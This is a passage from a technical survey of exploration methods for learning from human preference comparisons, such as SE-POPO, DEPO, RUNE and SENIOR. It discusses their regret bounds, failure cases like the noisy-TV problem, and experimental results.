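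The other factors in the regret bound are enormous, though. One term is d^(17/2) H^(11/2) multiplied by a further factor for the difficulty of inferring rewards. For 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound is larger than the greatest possible regret until the robot has completed more than 10²⁷ rounds. Wu and Sun say that the dependence on *d* and H could be loose, so the algorithm may work far better than the bound guarantees, but the theorem alone gives no reason to expect good results in a realistic number of rounds.

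For nonlinear problems, Wu and Sun propose Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS). It makes one posterior draw per round instead of two, compares the resulting policy with the previous one, and uses the same kind of rule for deciding when to request labels. Its regret also grows like √T, but only on average over problems drawn from the learner's prior, so there is no guarantee for a robot in a building that was very unlikely under the prior. Exact posteriors are rarely available for large models, so they suggest bootstrapping, which trains several models on resampled data and treats them as posterior draws.

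### Replacing features with smoothness

A linear MDP needs features that capture every transition, and in some problems this takes about as many features as there are states. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, instead assume that rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state and action. They express this assumption with a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two situations are. A robot that tries a door at nine o'clock then also learns something about the same door at five past nine.

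The PROSTO algorithm fits the reward to comparisons with kernel logistic regression and explores by adding a random smooth function to its value estimates. It receives one label per pair of trajectories, and its running time is polynomial in the number of episodes. Adding a fixed bonus for uncertainty about the whole trajectory would not work, because the agent chooses its first action before the trajectory is determined.

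For the Matérn family of kernels, a common choice in statistics, regret over K episodes grows like

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}}, \qquad b=1+\frac{2\nu}{m}$$

where ν measures smoothness and *m* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and action. The exponent is always below 1, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. This had not been proved before for preference feedback with these kernels.

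At this rate, average regret can fall very slowly. With ν = 2.5 and two dimensions, the exponent is about 0.80, and halving the average regret takes about 33 times as many episodes. With ten dimensions, the exponent is about 0.97, and halving it takes about a billion times as many. With a rate of √K, four times as many would be enough in either case. Smoothness therefore helps most when a few numbers describe the robot's situation, and hardly at all when its input comes from a camera.

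### How the guarantees compare

The bounds below omit logarithms and constants, and they define regret slightly differently. Pacchiano and colleagues and Pavlovic and colleagues average the regrets of the two policies in each round, while Wu and Sun add them. For Dueling RL with unknown transitions, the table gives the bound from the theorem, which differs from the one in the abstract. For PbOP, it gives the bound for the linear case, with d_P features for transitions and d_R for preferences.

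| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling RL, known transitions | Total reward linear in *d* trajectory features | Regret d√T, times factors for the reward range | Search over all policies |
| Dueling RL, unknown transitions | The same, with finitely many states and actions | Regret κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT) | Search over all policies |
| PbOP | Some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other | Regret in win probability: d_P√(HT) + d_R√T | Search over all policies |
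| Algorithm 3 of Chen, Jia and colleagues | Suitable sets of value, reward and comparison functions | Within ε after C_cov H³ log N/ε² labels | Maximisation with a minimisation inside |
| Dueling posterior sampling | Finitely many states and actions, rewards that add up over steps | Average regret goes to zero, at no stated rate | Posterior draws and ordinary planning |
| PR-LSVI | Linear MDP | Regret growing like √T, with very large factors in *d* and H | Polynomial time with Bradley-Terry raters |
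| PbTS | Known prior, small eluder dimensions | Regret growing like √T on average over the prior | Ordinary planning, but needs posterior draws |
| PROSTO | Rewards and transitions smooth under a known kernel | Regret growing more slowly than K, at a rate set by smoothness and dimension | Polynomial time in the number of episodes |

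## Which comparisons to ask for, and where optimism goes wrong

The exponential factor in many guarantees for learning from comparisons, such as κ in the bound for Dueling RL, comes from lopsided comparisons. If a learner pairs a promising response with a clearly bad one, it can predict the rater's answer and learns almost nothing from it.

### Three responses

Suppose a language model can give three responses to a prompt. An excellent explanation is worth 10, a decent one is worth 8, and gibberish is worth 0. If two responses differ in reward by Δ, one Bradley-Terry comparison carries this much information about Δ:

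$$I(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Statisticians call this the *Fisher information*. Halving it doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

| Pair | Difference | Better response wins | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and decent | 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| Decent and gibberish | 8 | 99.97% | 0.00034 |
| Excellent and gibberish | 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

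The learner can find out how much better the excellent response is than the decent one by comparing them directly. About 10 comparisons give an estimate with a standard error of 1, which is half the true difference. The learner could instead compare each response with the gibberish and subtract the results, but it would need more than 40,000 comparisons to reach the same standard error, because the excellent response loses to gibberish only once in 22,000 comparisons and the decent one once in 3,000.

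A useful pair of responses has similar rewards and a difference that is both uncertain and relevant to the choice of policy. Two copies of the same response have equal rewards, but comparing them adds no information because the difference is already known to be zero. Comparing two kinds of gibberish shows which is worse, but not how to answer the prompt.

### How an optimistic learner can get stuck

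XPO, VPO and SELM use optimism to choose the next policy, but their bonuses don't ensure that the resulting pairs are informative. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that the learner can therefore lose at least a fixed amount in every round (*linear regret*) for exponentially many rounds.

Their first example concerns VPO, which draws both responses from the current policy but measures optimism relative to a fixed calibration policy. Response A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. The reference policy produces each response with probability 1/3, and the calibration policy produces A with probability greater than 1/2.

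With probability 4/9, the first pair does not include A. VPO then looks for a reward function that fits the data and allows a large improvement on the calibration policy. Since that policy mostly gives A, the most optimistic assumption is that A has zero reward and that B or C has the highest possible reward. The next policy therefore almost never gives A, so the rater keeps comparing B and C, which can't reveal that A is better.

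However strong the bonus is, the learner has at least a 16% chance of losing at least 1/2 per round for about ½ exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest reward it allows. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds. But the proof requires a calibration policy that favours the best response, so it doesn't show that VPO fails when calibrated on mediocre behaviour.

One remedy is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that the rater judges the difference the learner is optimistic about. XPO does this with the reference policy. Li and Yan's second example, which matches the three responses above, shows how this can fail too. Suppose the reference policy gives the excellent and decent responses once in 11,000 attempts each, and otherwise produces gibberish. The second response is then almost always gibberish, and both good responses beat it every time. An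 optimistic learner assigns both of them the highest possible reward and uses them equally often. With β = 0.1, it loses about 0.93 per round.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the learner stays in this position for about 11,000 rounds, although they guarantee a loss of only 0.01 per round. The number of rounds grows like exp(r_max) if good responses are rare enough under the reference policy. This is consistent with the guarantee for XPO, which contains a factor of exp(2R_max).

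Wu and colleagues' greedy method pairs responses in the same way, but its bound does not reflect the problem because the analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1. In that range, even the most lopsided comparison has an information value of 0.197. The bound that Wang and colleagues proved without the eluder dimension also holds for comparisons, with the same exponential factor in 1/β.

### Comparing each policy with the previous one

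Li and Yan solve this by letting the calibration policy change. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the previous policy. It then chooses the next policy by measuring optimism relative to the current policy. Once the learner stops producing gibberish, the comparisons are between the excellent and decent responses.

The main step in the proof splits each round's regret into two parts. The first measures how well the chosen reward function fits past comparisons. The second is the error in the predicted reward difference between a response from the current policy and one from the previous policy. The rater judges this kind of pair, so the error cannot stay large for long.

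The resulting regret grows like

$$m^{\beta}\, T^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses and r_max. The number *m* measures how badly the reference policy underrates responses that people strongly prefer, and is about 11,000 in the example. With β = 0.1, the factor *m*ᵝ is only 2.5 and regret grows like T^0.52, which is close to √T. With β = 1, the factor is 11,000 and the exponent is 2/3. Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factor.

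The analysis covers a single choice from a fixed list, without prompts. Even with no KL penalty, the bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it is not useful for a language model. Li and Yan report no experiments.

### Climbing in steps with SE-POPO

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor to the conversion of win rates into rewards. For small errors,

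$$\text{error in reward difference} \approx \frac{\text{error in win probability}}{\sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))}$$

An error of 0.001 in a learner's predicted win probability produces an error of 0.004 in its estimate of the reward difference when the two responses are equally good, but an error of about 3 when the true difference is 8. The rater's choices directly limit only the error in win probability, so earlier proofs had to multiply that error by the largest possible conversion factor, which is about exp(R_max).

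Their algorithm has an inner part, called POPO, and an outer part, called SE-POPO. POPO draws one response from its current policy and the other from a fixed policy called the *sampler*, π_sam. Its bonus is the predicted win rate against the sampler, not the predicted reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\left\{-L(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\left[\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right)\right]\right\}$$

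Here L(π) is the DPO loss. If preference probabilities are linear in *d* features and β is small enough, POPO's regret in win probability grows like √(dT), with no factor for the reward range.

A policy can have a high win rate against gibberish and still be poor, so SE-POPO keeps replacing the sampler. It first runs POPO against the reference policy, then uses each resulting policy as the sampler for the next run. Suppose the first sampler has a reward of 0, the best response has a reward of 10, and each run comes within 5 percentage points of the best possible win rate. The first run must then win about 95% of its comparisons, which requires a reward of at least 2.9. The second must beat that policy by a similar margin, which requires at least 5.9. The third and fourth runs reach at least 8.5 and 9.7.

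The proof depends on a lemma about pairs in which the learner's response is better than the sampler's by at most 1. For these pairs, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win probability. About R_max runs are enough to bring the sampler close to the best policy. The total number of comparisons grows like

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

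where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. If R_max is 5, the seventh power is about 78,000, compared with about 500 million for the corresponding factor in XPO. If R_max is 10, the figures are 10 million and 2 × 10¹⁷.

Computing the exact bonus requires fresh responses from the policy during every update, which was too slow for the experiments, so Chen and colleagues removed the first log-ratio. The remaining term lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, much as XPO lowers the probability of the reference policy's. They proved that removing the log-ratio changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the regret guarantee still holds for small β.

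Llama-3-8B was trained for three iterations with labels from a preference model. The first two columns of win rates below use that same model as the judge, while AlpacaEval 2 uses a different one.

| Method | Held-out training prompts (%) | AlpacaEval prompts (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4 | 91.3 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0 | 91.8 | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3 | 92.4 | 40.1 |

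SE-POPO comes first in every column, but it leads XPO by only 0.3, 0.6 and 1.9 points. Random seeds alone can change AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3 to 4 points, according to Xie and colleagues. Chen and colleagues consider the first two columns, where the leads are smallest, more relevant because developers normally use the same source of preferences for training and evaluation. XPO and SE-POPO both produced responses about 4% longer than iterative DPO's, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus.

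A smaller experiment tested the choice of the second response more directly. It used iterative DPO without a bonus and drew the second response from either the current policy or the reference policy. After two iterations, both versions won about 87% of comparisons with the starting model, but the average reward was −3.35 with the current policy and −4.09 with the reference policy. After three iterations, the win rates were 91.2% with the current policy and 89.4% with the reference policy. This fits the theory that a model trained on easy comparisons learns to beat its starting point but not to improve much further. However, drawing both responses from the current policy can still produce identical pairs when that policy is nearly deterministic.

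### A bonus that cancels itself out

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* identifies a different fault, in the formula for the bonus. Without its calibration policy, VPO's bonus would be J⋆(r), the best possible score on the KL-regularised objective if the reward function *r* were correct:

$$J^{\star}(r)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

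DPO-style methods replace *r*(y) with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The bonus then becomes

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=\beta\log\sum_y\pi(y)=\beta\log 1=0$$

The bonus is zero for every policy, so training gives the same result as DPO without a bonus. In the corridor example where online DPO got stuck, the reference policy and the bold policy would both get a bonus of 0, and the robot would keep going right.

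DPO's substitution causes the problem by adding a constant to each reward function so that its best possible score is zero. Measuring scores relative to a baseline policy, as XPO and VPO do, solves it. The paper acknowledges that the versions of XPO, VPO and SELM used in practice are effective. Its criticism applies to the formula without a baseline and does not undermine the theorem for XPO.

The uncorrected formula can do harm with other penalties. If the penalty is the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses. This average is highest when the policy equals the reference, so the bonus pushes the learner toward the reference. XPO's bonus pushes the learner the other way, because it lowers the same average.

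The proposed General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is a family of formulas that avoid this. With the usual KL penalty, the simplest version subtracts the average probability that the policy gives to the reference policy's responses. Another adds the average of 1/π(y) over the same responses. The theorems show that every version meets the paper's condition for optimism, which is that the incentive to make a response more likely must be weaker if the reference policy gives that response more often. They don't bound the number of labels GEB needs.

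With the usual KL penalty, three versions of GEB won 74.3% to 75.0% of comparisons on Llama-3-8B, while DPO won 73.1%, SELM 74.2%, XPO 72.4% and VPO 71.6%. With a penalty based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, the uncorrected bonus scored 1.2 and 2.9 points lower than no bonus on the two models tested.

A second experiment tested exploration more directly. It started with 17,000 maths problems and removed about 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. The model then trained on the rest, which it rarely solved at first. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved within 16 attempts.

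| Benchmark | DPO | GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8 | 92.8–93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6–65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2–29.5 |

These gains are larger than those on the chat benchmarks, and they appear where the theory predicts exploration should help most. But the experiment compared GEB only with DPO, so it is unclear whether XPO would have done as well. On ordinary prompts, GEB barely changed the variety of wording. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.270 with DPO and 0.269 to 0.274 with GEB.

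### Keeping track of what raters have already judged

The bonuses in XPO and GEB depend on how often the reference policy gives a response, so they can make a rare response more likely even after raters have rejected it a hundred times. DEPO, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead keeps a record of past comparisons.

It represents each response by the average of the language model's last-layer activations, reduced to 512 numbers. The difference between the two representations in a pair is a vector ψ. As in Dueling RL, a matrix V adds up the products ψψᵀ over all past pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a new pair is then

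$$b=\gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}$$

where γ sets its overall size. If ψ has length 1 and the multiple of the identity is 1, the uncertainty about a completely new kind of pair is γ. After 100 comparisons of the same kind, it falls to 0.10γ. DEPO adds *b* to the predicted reward difference inside POPO's bonus, so a response gets extra credit if past comparisons say little about how it would fare against the sampler's.

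DEPO's regret in win probability grows like √T, but the bound contains a factor exponential in the reward scale, which SE-POPO had removed. A second bound, meant to be tighter when the comparisons are diverse, does not improve on the d√T term in the general bound. Its main term is √(dT/g), where *g* measures how well new pairs cover the least-covered direction. Since ψ has length at most 1, *g* is at most 1/d, so this term is at least d√T.

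DEPO's training method also differs from its theory. Like SE-POPO, DEPO avoids generating fresh responses at every update, so the uncertainty term in its practical objective is a fixed number for each recorded pair. This term affects training only by changing the slope of the logistic function. When the policy is close to the reference, a larger uncertainty makes the slope smaller, which weakens the bonus on the pairs it is supposed to emphasise.

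Still, DEPO did slightly better than the other methods in the same three-iteration test. It scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.1% for POPO and 38.2% for XPO, with reported error margins of about 0.7 points. On held-out prompts, it won 74.1% of comparisons, against 73.2% for POPO. Doubling the bonus strength reduced this to 72.4%, about the same as DPO without a bonus. The comparisons DEPO collected also covered more directions in representation space than those of the other methods.

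The gains were larger on programming problems, where tests determined which of two programs was better. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems and 18.8% of the medium ones, compared with 58.4% and 15.2% for XPO, the next best method. On the hard problems, the lead was only 0.3 points.

### Choosing all the pairs in advance

The results so far in this section concern single responses, either one choice from a list (Li and Yan's theory) or one answer to a prompt (SE-POPO, GEB and DEPO). They don't cover tasks with random transitions, such as a robot using an unreliable door or a chatbot talking with an unpredictable user. Methods that plan their comparisons separately from learning the policy can handle these tasks, because they estimate the transitions before choosing which comparisons to ask for.

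The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, called REGIME, does this as follows:

1. The robot explores without any reward until it has accurate estimates of the transition probabilities.
2. From these estimates, the algorithm calculates the average features of every policy. It picks the pair of policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and repeats this until it has enough pairs.
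3. The robot runs each pair of policies once, and raters then judge all the resulting pairs of trajectories.
4. The algorithm fits a reward function and computes the best policy for it.

Step 2 needs no answers from raters, because coverage depends only on the features. The same trajectories can therefore serve several raters who want different things. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of steps, REGIME needs

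$$N_{\text{pairs}}\approx\frac{S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N_{\text{labels}}\approx\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 features, κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 40 million pairs of trajectories but only 250,000 labels. Zhan and colleagues calculate that Dueling RL needs the same number of pairs and a label for each one. The number of labels doesn't depend on the number of states, and for linear MDPs, another version of REGIME makes the number of pairs independent of it too. But step 2 requires a search over pairs of policies, and the same kind of search makes Dueling RL impractical.

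Because REGIME chooses every pair before it sees any answers, it cannot learn to avoid lopsided comparisons. If total reward can reach 10, κ² is about 500 million. Zhan and colleagues therefore also analyse a rater who compares two actions in the same state, judging each by the reward the robot could expect if it acted perfectly afterwards. The exponential factor then depends on how much reward the worst single mistake can lose, instead of on the total reward. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions and earns 1 for each correct turn, and a wrong turn loses only that 1. Comparing whole trajectories gives κ ≈ 500 million, while comparing single turns gives κ ≈ 5. But this rater, like any who judges decisions instead of outcomes, has to know how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

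### Asking about simulated trajectories

REGIME still needs a robot that can explore freely. In a hospital, an algorithm may have only records of past treatment, though doctors can still answer questions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sim-OPRL, a method designed for this situation. An earlier method, OPRL, asks raters to compare recorded trajectories. Sim-OPRL uses the recordings to build a model of the transitions and asks raters to compare trajectories simulated in that model.

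Sim-OPRL first finds every policy that would be best under some reward function consistent with the rater's answers so far. From these, it picks the two whose simulated runs leave the most uncertainty about which one the rater would prefer. It runs both in the model and shows the rater the results. Sim-OPRL is optimistic about rewards, because it keeps considering any policy that might be the best. But it is pessimistic about transitions and avoids situations that the recordings cover poorly, because it can't test what would really happen there.

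The difference between the final policy's value and the best possible value is at most

$$\varepsilon_T+2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(N_R/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of labels, N_R measures the size of the set of reward functions, *c* is a constant, and ε_T is the error due to the transition model. The bound for OPRL multiplies the second term by a measure of how well the recorded trajectories cover the best policy, which can be very large. Sim-OPRL avoids this factor because it simulates the trajectories it wants to ask about. However, ε_T still depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy.

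Pace and colleagues counted the labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best return on a scale from 0 to 100. OPRL chose the recorded pairs for which its estimates were most uncertain. PbOP had the advantage of collecting new trajectories in the real environment.

| Environment | OPRL | Sim-OPRL | PbOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP, a very small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
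| MiniGrid, four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In the sepsis simulation, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many labels as OPRL, but three times as many as PbOP. These experiments used ensembles of neural networks to estimate uncertainty, because the exact sets of plausible models in the theory are too hard to compute.

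More labels cannot make up for a poor transition model. Sim-OPRL needs a number of labels proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)² to come within ε of the best policy. If ε is 0.10, reducing ε_T from 0.09 to 0.05 cuts the number of labels by a factor of 25. If ε_T is above 0.10, the theorem does not guarantee success with any number of labels. In the Star MDP, Sim-OPRL needed fewer labels when it had more recordings, and it did worse when Pace and colleagues removed its pessimism about transitions.

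## Disagreement among reward models as a guide to exploration

Posterior sampling theory assumes an exact posterior over reward functions. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) notes that computing or sampling from this posterior is intractable for nearly all reward models at the scale of language models. In practice, developers instead train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same comparisons, starting each from different random parameters. The learner then explores where the models' scores differ.

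Suppose raters have compared many quick deliveries with slow ones, but the robot has never left a parcel with a neighbour. Three reward models might score a quick delivery at 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1, because the comparisons tightly constrain that score. They might score leaving the parcel with a neighbour at 2, 5 and 8, because no comparison constrains that score. The standard deviation is 0.1 for the first and 3 for the second, so the robot should try leaving a parcel with a neighbour and show raters the result.

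The guarantees for posterior sampling don't apply to ensembles, because the spread of an ensemble's predictions need not match the real uncertainty. Models with the same design and training data can all give the same wrong score.

### What more data can remove

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as the learner collects data. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and no amount of data removes it. If the robot doesn't know whether the door is open 60% or 80% of the time, its uncertainty about the odds is epistemic. Even after it learns the odds, it can't be sure the door will be open on the next trip, and that remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

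Raters are also partly random. Suppose M reward models each predict the probability *pᵢ* that the rater will prefer the first of two trajectories, and let p̄ be the average prediction. The variance of the rater's answer then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i(1-p_i)+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the rater's inconsistency as predicted by the models, and the second is the models' disagreement. If every model predicts 0.5, the total is 0.25 and all of it is inconsistency. If half the models predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is disagreement. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, yet the rater's answer is much more useful in the second. A learner that picks the pair with the most uncertain average prediction treats both cases the same, and might keep asking about two trajectories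 it has already learned are equally good.

### The noisy television

Exploration bonuses go wrong in a similar way when the learner mistakes randomness in the environment for something it could learn. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments with no reward except surprise. After each step, the agent received

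$$r_t=-\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1})\mid x_t,a_t\big)$$

where φ(x) is a compact description of what the agent observed and *p* is the probability that its own prediction model gave to that observation. Familiar places become predictable and stop paying, so the agent moves on. This worked surprisingly well. The better version of the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although it never saw the score during training.

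When transitions are random, though, even a perfect prediction model leaves an average bonus equal to the entropy of the transition. A door that is open 60% of the time would give an average bonus of 0.67 per visit forever, and a television that shows one of 1,000 pictures at random would give 6.9. A clear corridor gives no bonus once the robot has learned it, so the robot gets the largest bonus by sitting in front of the television. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a 3D maze by giving the agent control of a television.

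According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the noisy TV problem dates to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards. One remedy was to predict only what the agent can affect, but this fails if the agent has a remote control for the TV. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) also lists noise that the agent causes as a possible trap.

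Counting visits doesn't solve the problem either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for an observation that the agent has already made N times. With four possible observations, a display that shows all four equally often gives a total bonus of 34.6 over 100 steps, while one that never changes gives 18.6. In the paper's example, the agent therefore receives a larger total bonus over a long enough period by keeping a changing display active than by making an informative inspection.

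An ensemble of prediction models does better because its members can give similar estimates of the average outcome even when they cannot predict the next one. If each model trains on its own resample of *n* observations, their estimates differ by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In this example, σ is 0.49 for the door, whose outcome is 1 for open and 0 for shut, and 10 for the television's brightness.

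| Visits to each | Typical error, door | Typical error, television | Disagreement, door | Disagreement, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 10 | 0.049 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

A robot that follows disagreement will eventually leave the television, but after 100 visits to each, the television still gives 20 times as much reward as the door. This fits Hou and colleagues' criticism that uncertainty-based methods waste many samples on noise before moving on. Their own method instead rewards *learning progress*, the amount by which the latest update reduced the model's expected error. On pure noise, that reduction averages zero once the model has learned what little it can. Their method explored more of a noisy 3D maze than earlier methods and scored higher on Atari games, though none of these tests involved preferences.

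When a television shows random pictures, a reward ensemble scores them instead of predicting them, so randomness alone doesn't create an exploration bonus. The models may disagree about each new picture at first because it is unfamiliar, but they agree once they have all learned from the human comparisons that the pictures don't matter.

A reward ensemble's greater weakness is that it ignores uncertainty about transitions. Suppose the robot has learned the rewards 7, 5 and 0 exactly but has tried the door only once. All its reward models agree, so the bonus gives the robot no reason to try the door again and learn how often it is open.

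### Exploring before the first label

At the start of training, a robot that moves at random gives a rater little to judge. Two clips of an arm twitching in place look much the same. PEBBLE, an algorithm from 2021, therefore begins with reward-free exploration. It trains the policy to maximise the entropy of the states it visits,

$$\mathcal H(s)=-\mathbb E_{s}\big[\log p(s)\big]$$

which is highest when visits are spread evenly. In practice, the agent earns a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited. A noisy television would defeat this too, because each random picture looks like a new and distant state.

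*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used this pretraining in a benchmark with two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. The paper focused mainly on unreliable raters. One simulated rater always picks the clip with the higher reward, while others follow the Bradley-Terry model, make mistakes 10% of the time, or give too much weight to the end of a clip. PEBBLE and an older method performed fairly well when the labels were correct but often poorly when raters could give wrong ones.

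The benchmark also compared ways of choosing pairs of clips for the rater. On the four-legged robot, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of a single prediction beat random choice, but choosing pairs to cover many different situations did not. Entropy is high both when two clips are equally good and when the reward model hasn't learned which is better, though this did not visibly hurt the entropy method here. When the rater could declare a tie, both uncertainty-based methods received more ties than the others, yet they still led to better policies.

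### Adding disagreement to the reward

B-Pref used disagreement to choose among clips that the robot had already produced. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also used it to decide where the robot should go. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and gives the agent the following reward for each step:

$$r_t^{\text{total}}=\hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t)+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

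The two terms are the mean and standard deviation of the three predicted rewards. β_t sets the strength of the bonus and is unrelated to the KL penalty. It starts at 0.05 and decays at a rate ρ that Liang and colleagues tuned. At the middle setting, ρ = 0.0001, β_t halves about every 6,900 steps.

Since each predicted reward lies between −1 and 1, the bonus is small. If the models score an action at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the bonus is 0.015. The agent would prefer this action to one that all three models score at 0.51, but not to one that they all score at 0.52. RUNE therefore mainly affects choices between actions with similar predicted rewards, although small bonuses can add up over a long trajectory.

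The main tests used robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard simulated benchmark, and a simulated rater that never makes mistakes. The table shows final success rates, averaged over five runs, for the smaller of the two label budgets tested on each task.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE (%) | PEBBLE with RUNE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94 | 99 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80 | 90 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64 | 80 |
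| Door Open | 2,000 | 90 | 100 |
| Door Close | 500 | 80 | 100 |
| Window Close | 500 | 86 | 99 |

Adding RUNE to PEBBLE raises the average success rate from 82% to 95%. PEBBLE alone averaged 90% with twice as many labels, so RUNE more than made up for halving the label budget. But the evidence for some of the gains on individual tasks is weak. PEBBLE's result on Door Close has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four complete successes and one complete failure would give.

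RUNE also learned faster than methods that used three other bonuses, based on state entropy, prediction error and disagreement among transition models. All three improved on PEBBLE as well. The comparison suggests that directing exploration toward what the rater might care about helps, at least when how the environment responds to actions is not very uncertain.

### Uncertain states and useful states

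The reward can be uncertain in states that are irrelevant to the task. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) plotted where a robot's gripper went as the robot learned to lock a door. RUNE showed no clear tendency to explore around the lock. The researchers attribute this to RUNE's preference for states where the reward is uncertain, whether or not they matter to the task.

SENIOR does not use ensemble disagreement for its bonus. It compares how often a gripper position **p** appears in data from the labelled comparisons with how often it appears in the robot's recent experience:

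$$g(\mathbf p)=\frac{\hat f_{\text{preference}}(\mathbf p)}{\hat f_{\text{exploration}}(\mathbf p)}$$

The method rescales this ratio to between 0 and 1 and adds it to the predicted reward with a weight that decays over time. If the estimated density near the lock is ten times as high in the preference data as in recent experience, the ratio before rescaling is 10 and the robot earns a large bonus for going there. SENIOR also selects clips for the rater in which the gripper moves noticeably and in different directions, because people can compare these easily.

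Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks with 250 or 1,000 labels each. They added SENIOR and RUNE separately to PEBBLE and to Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which also adjusts its reward model according to how well the resulting value function fits the preferences. The table shows average success rates after a million steps.

| Base method | Alone (%) | With RUNE (%) | With SENIOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
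| PEBBLE | 53 | 60 | 86 |
| MRN | 54 | 70 | 97 |

The bonus accounts for only part of the large gains over RUNE. When Ni and colleagues removed either the bonus or the new way of choosing clips, the method still did better than MRN, but it worked best with both. Performance fell sharply when 10% of the rater's labels were wrong.

SENIOR largely avoids the noisy television problem because its bonus depends only on the position of the gripper, so the pictures on a screen cannot affect it. For the same reason, the bonus is the same whether a door is open or shut, so it would not lead a robot to return to the door to learn how often it is open.

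### Adding uncertainty about transitions

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use ensembles for the transitions and the value function as well as for the reward. Their robot plans each move by simulating possible action sequences a few steps ahead. It looks for the sequence with the highest average value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\Big(\mu^r+\lambda_r\sigma^r+\lambda_d\sigma^d\Big)+\gamma^H\Big(\mu^q+\lambda_q\sigma^q\Big)$$

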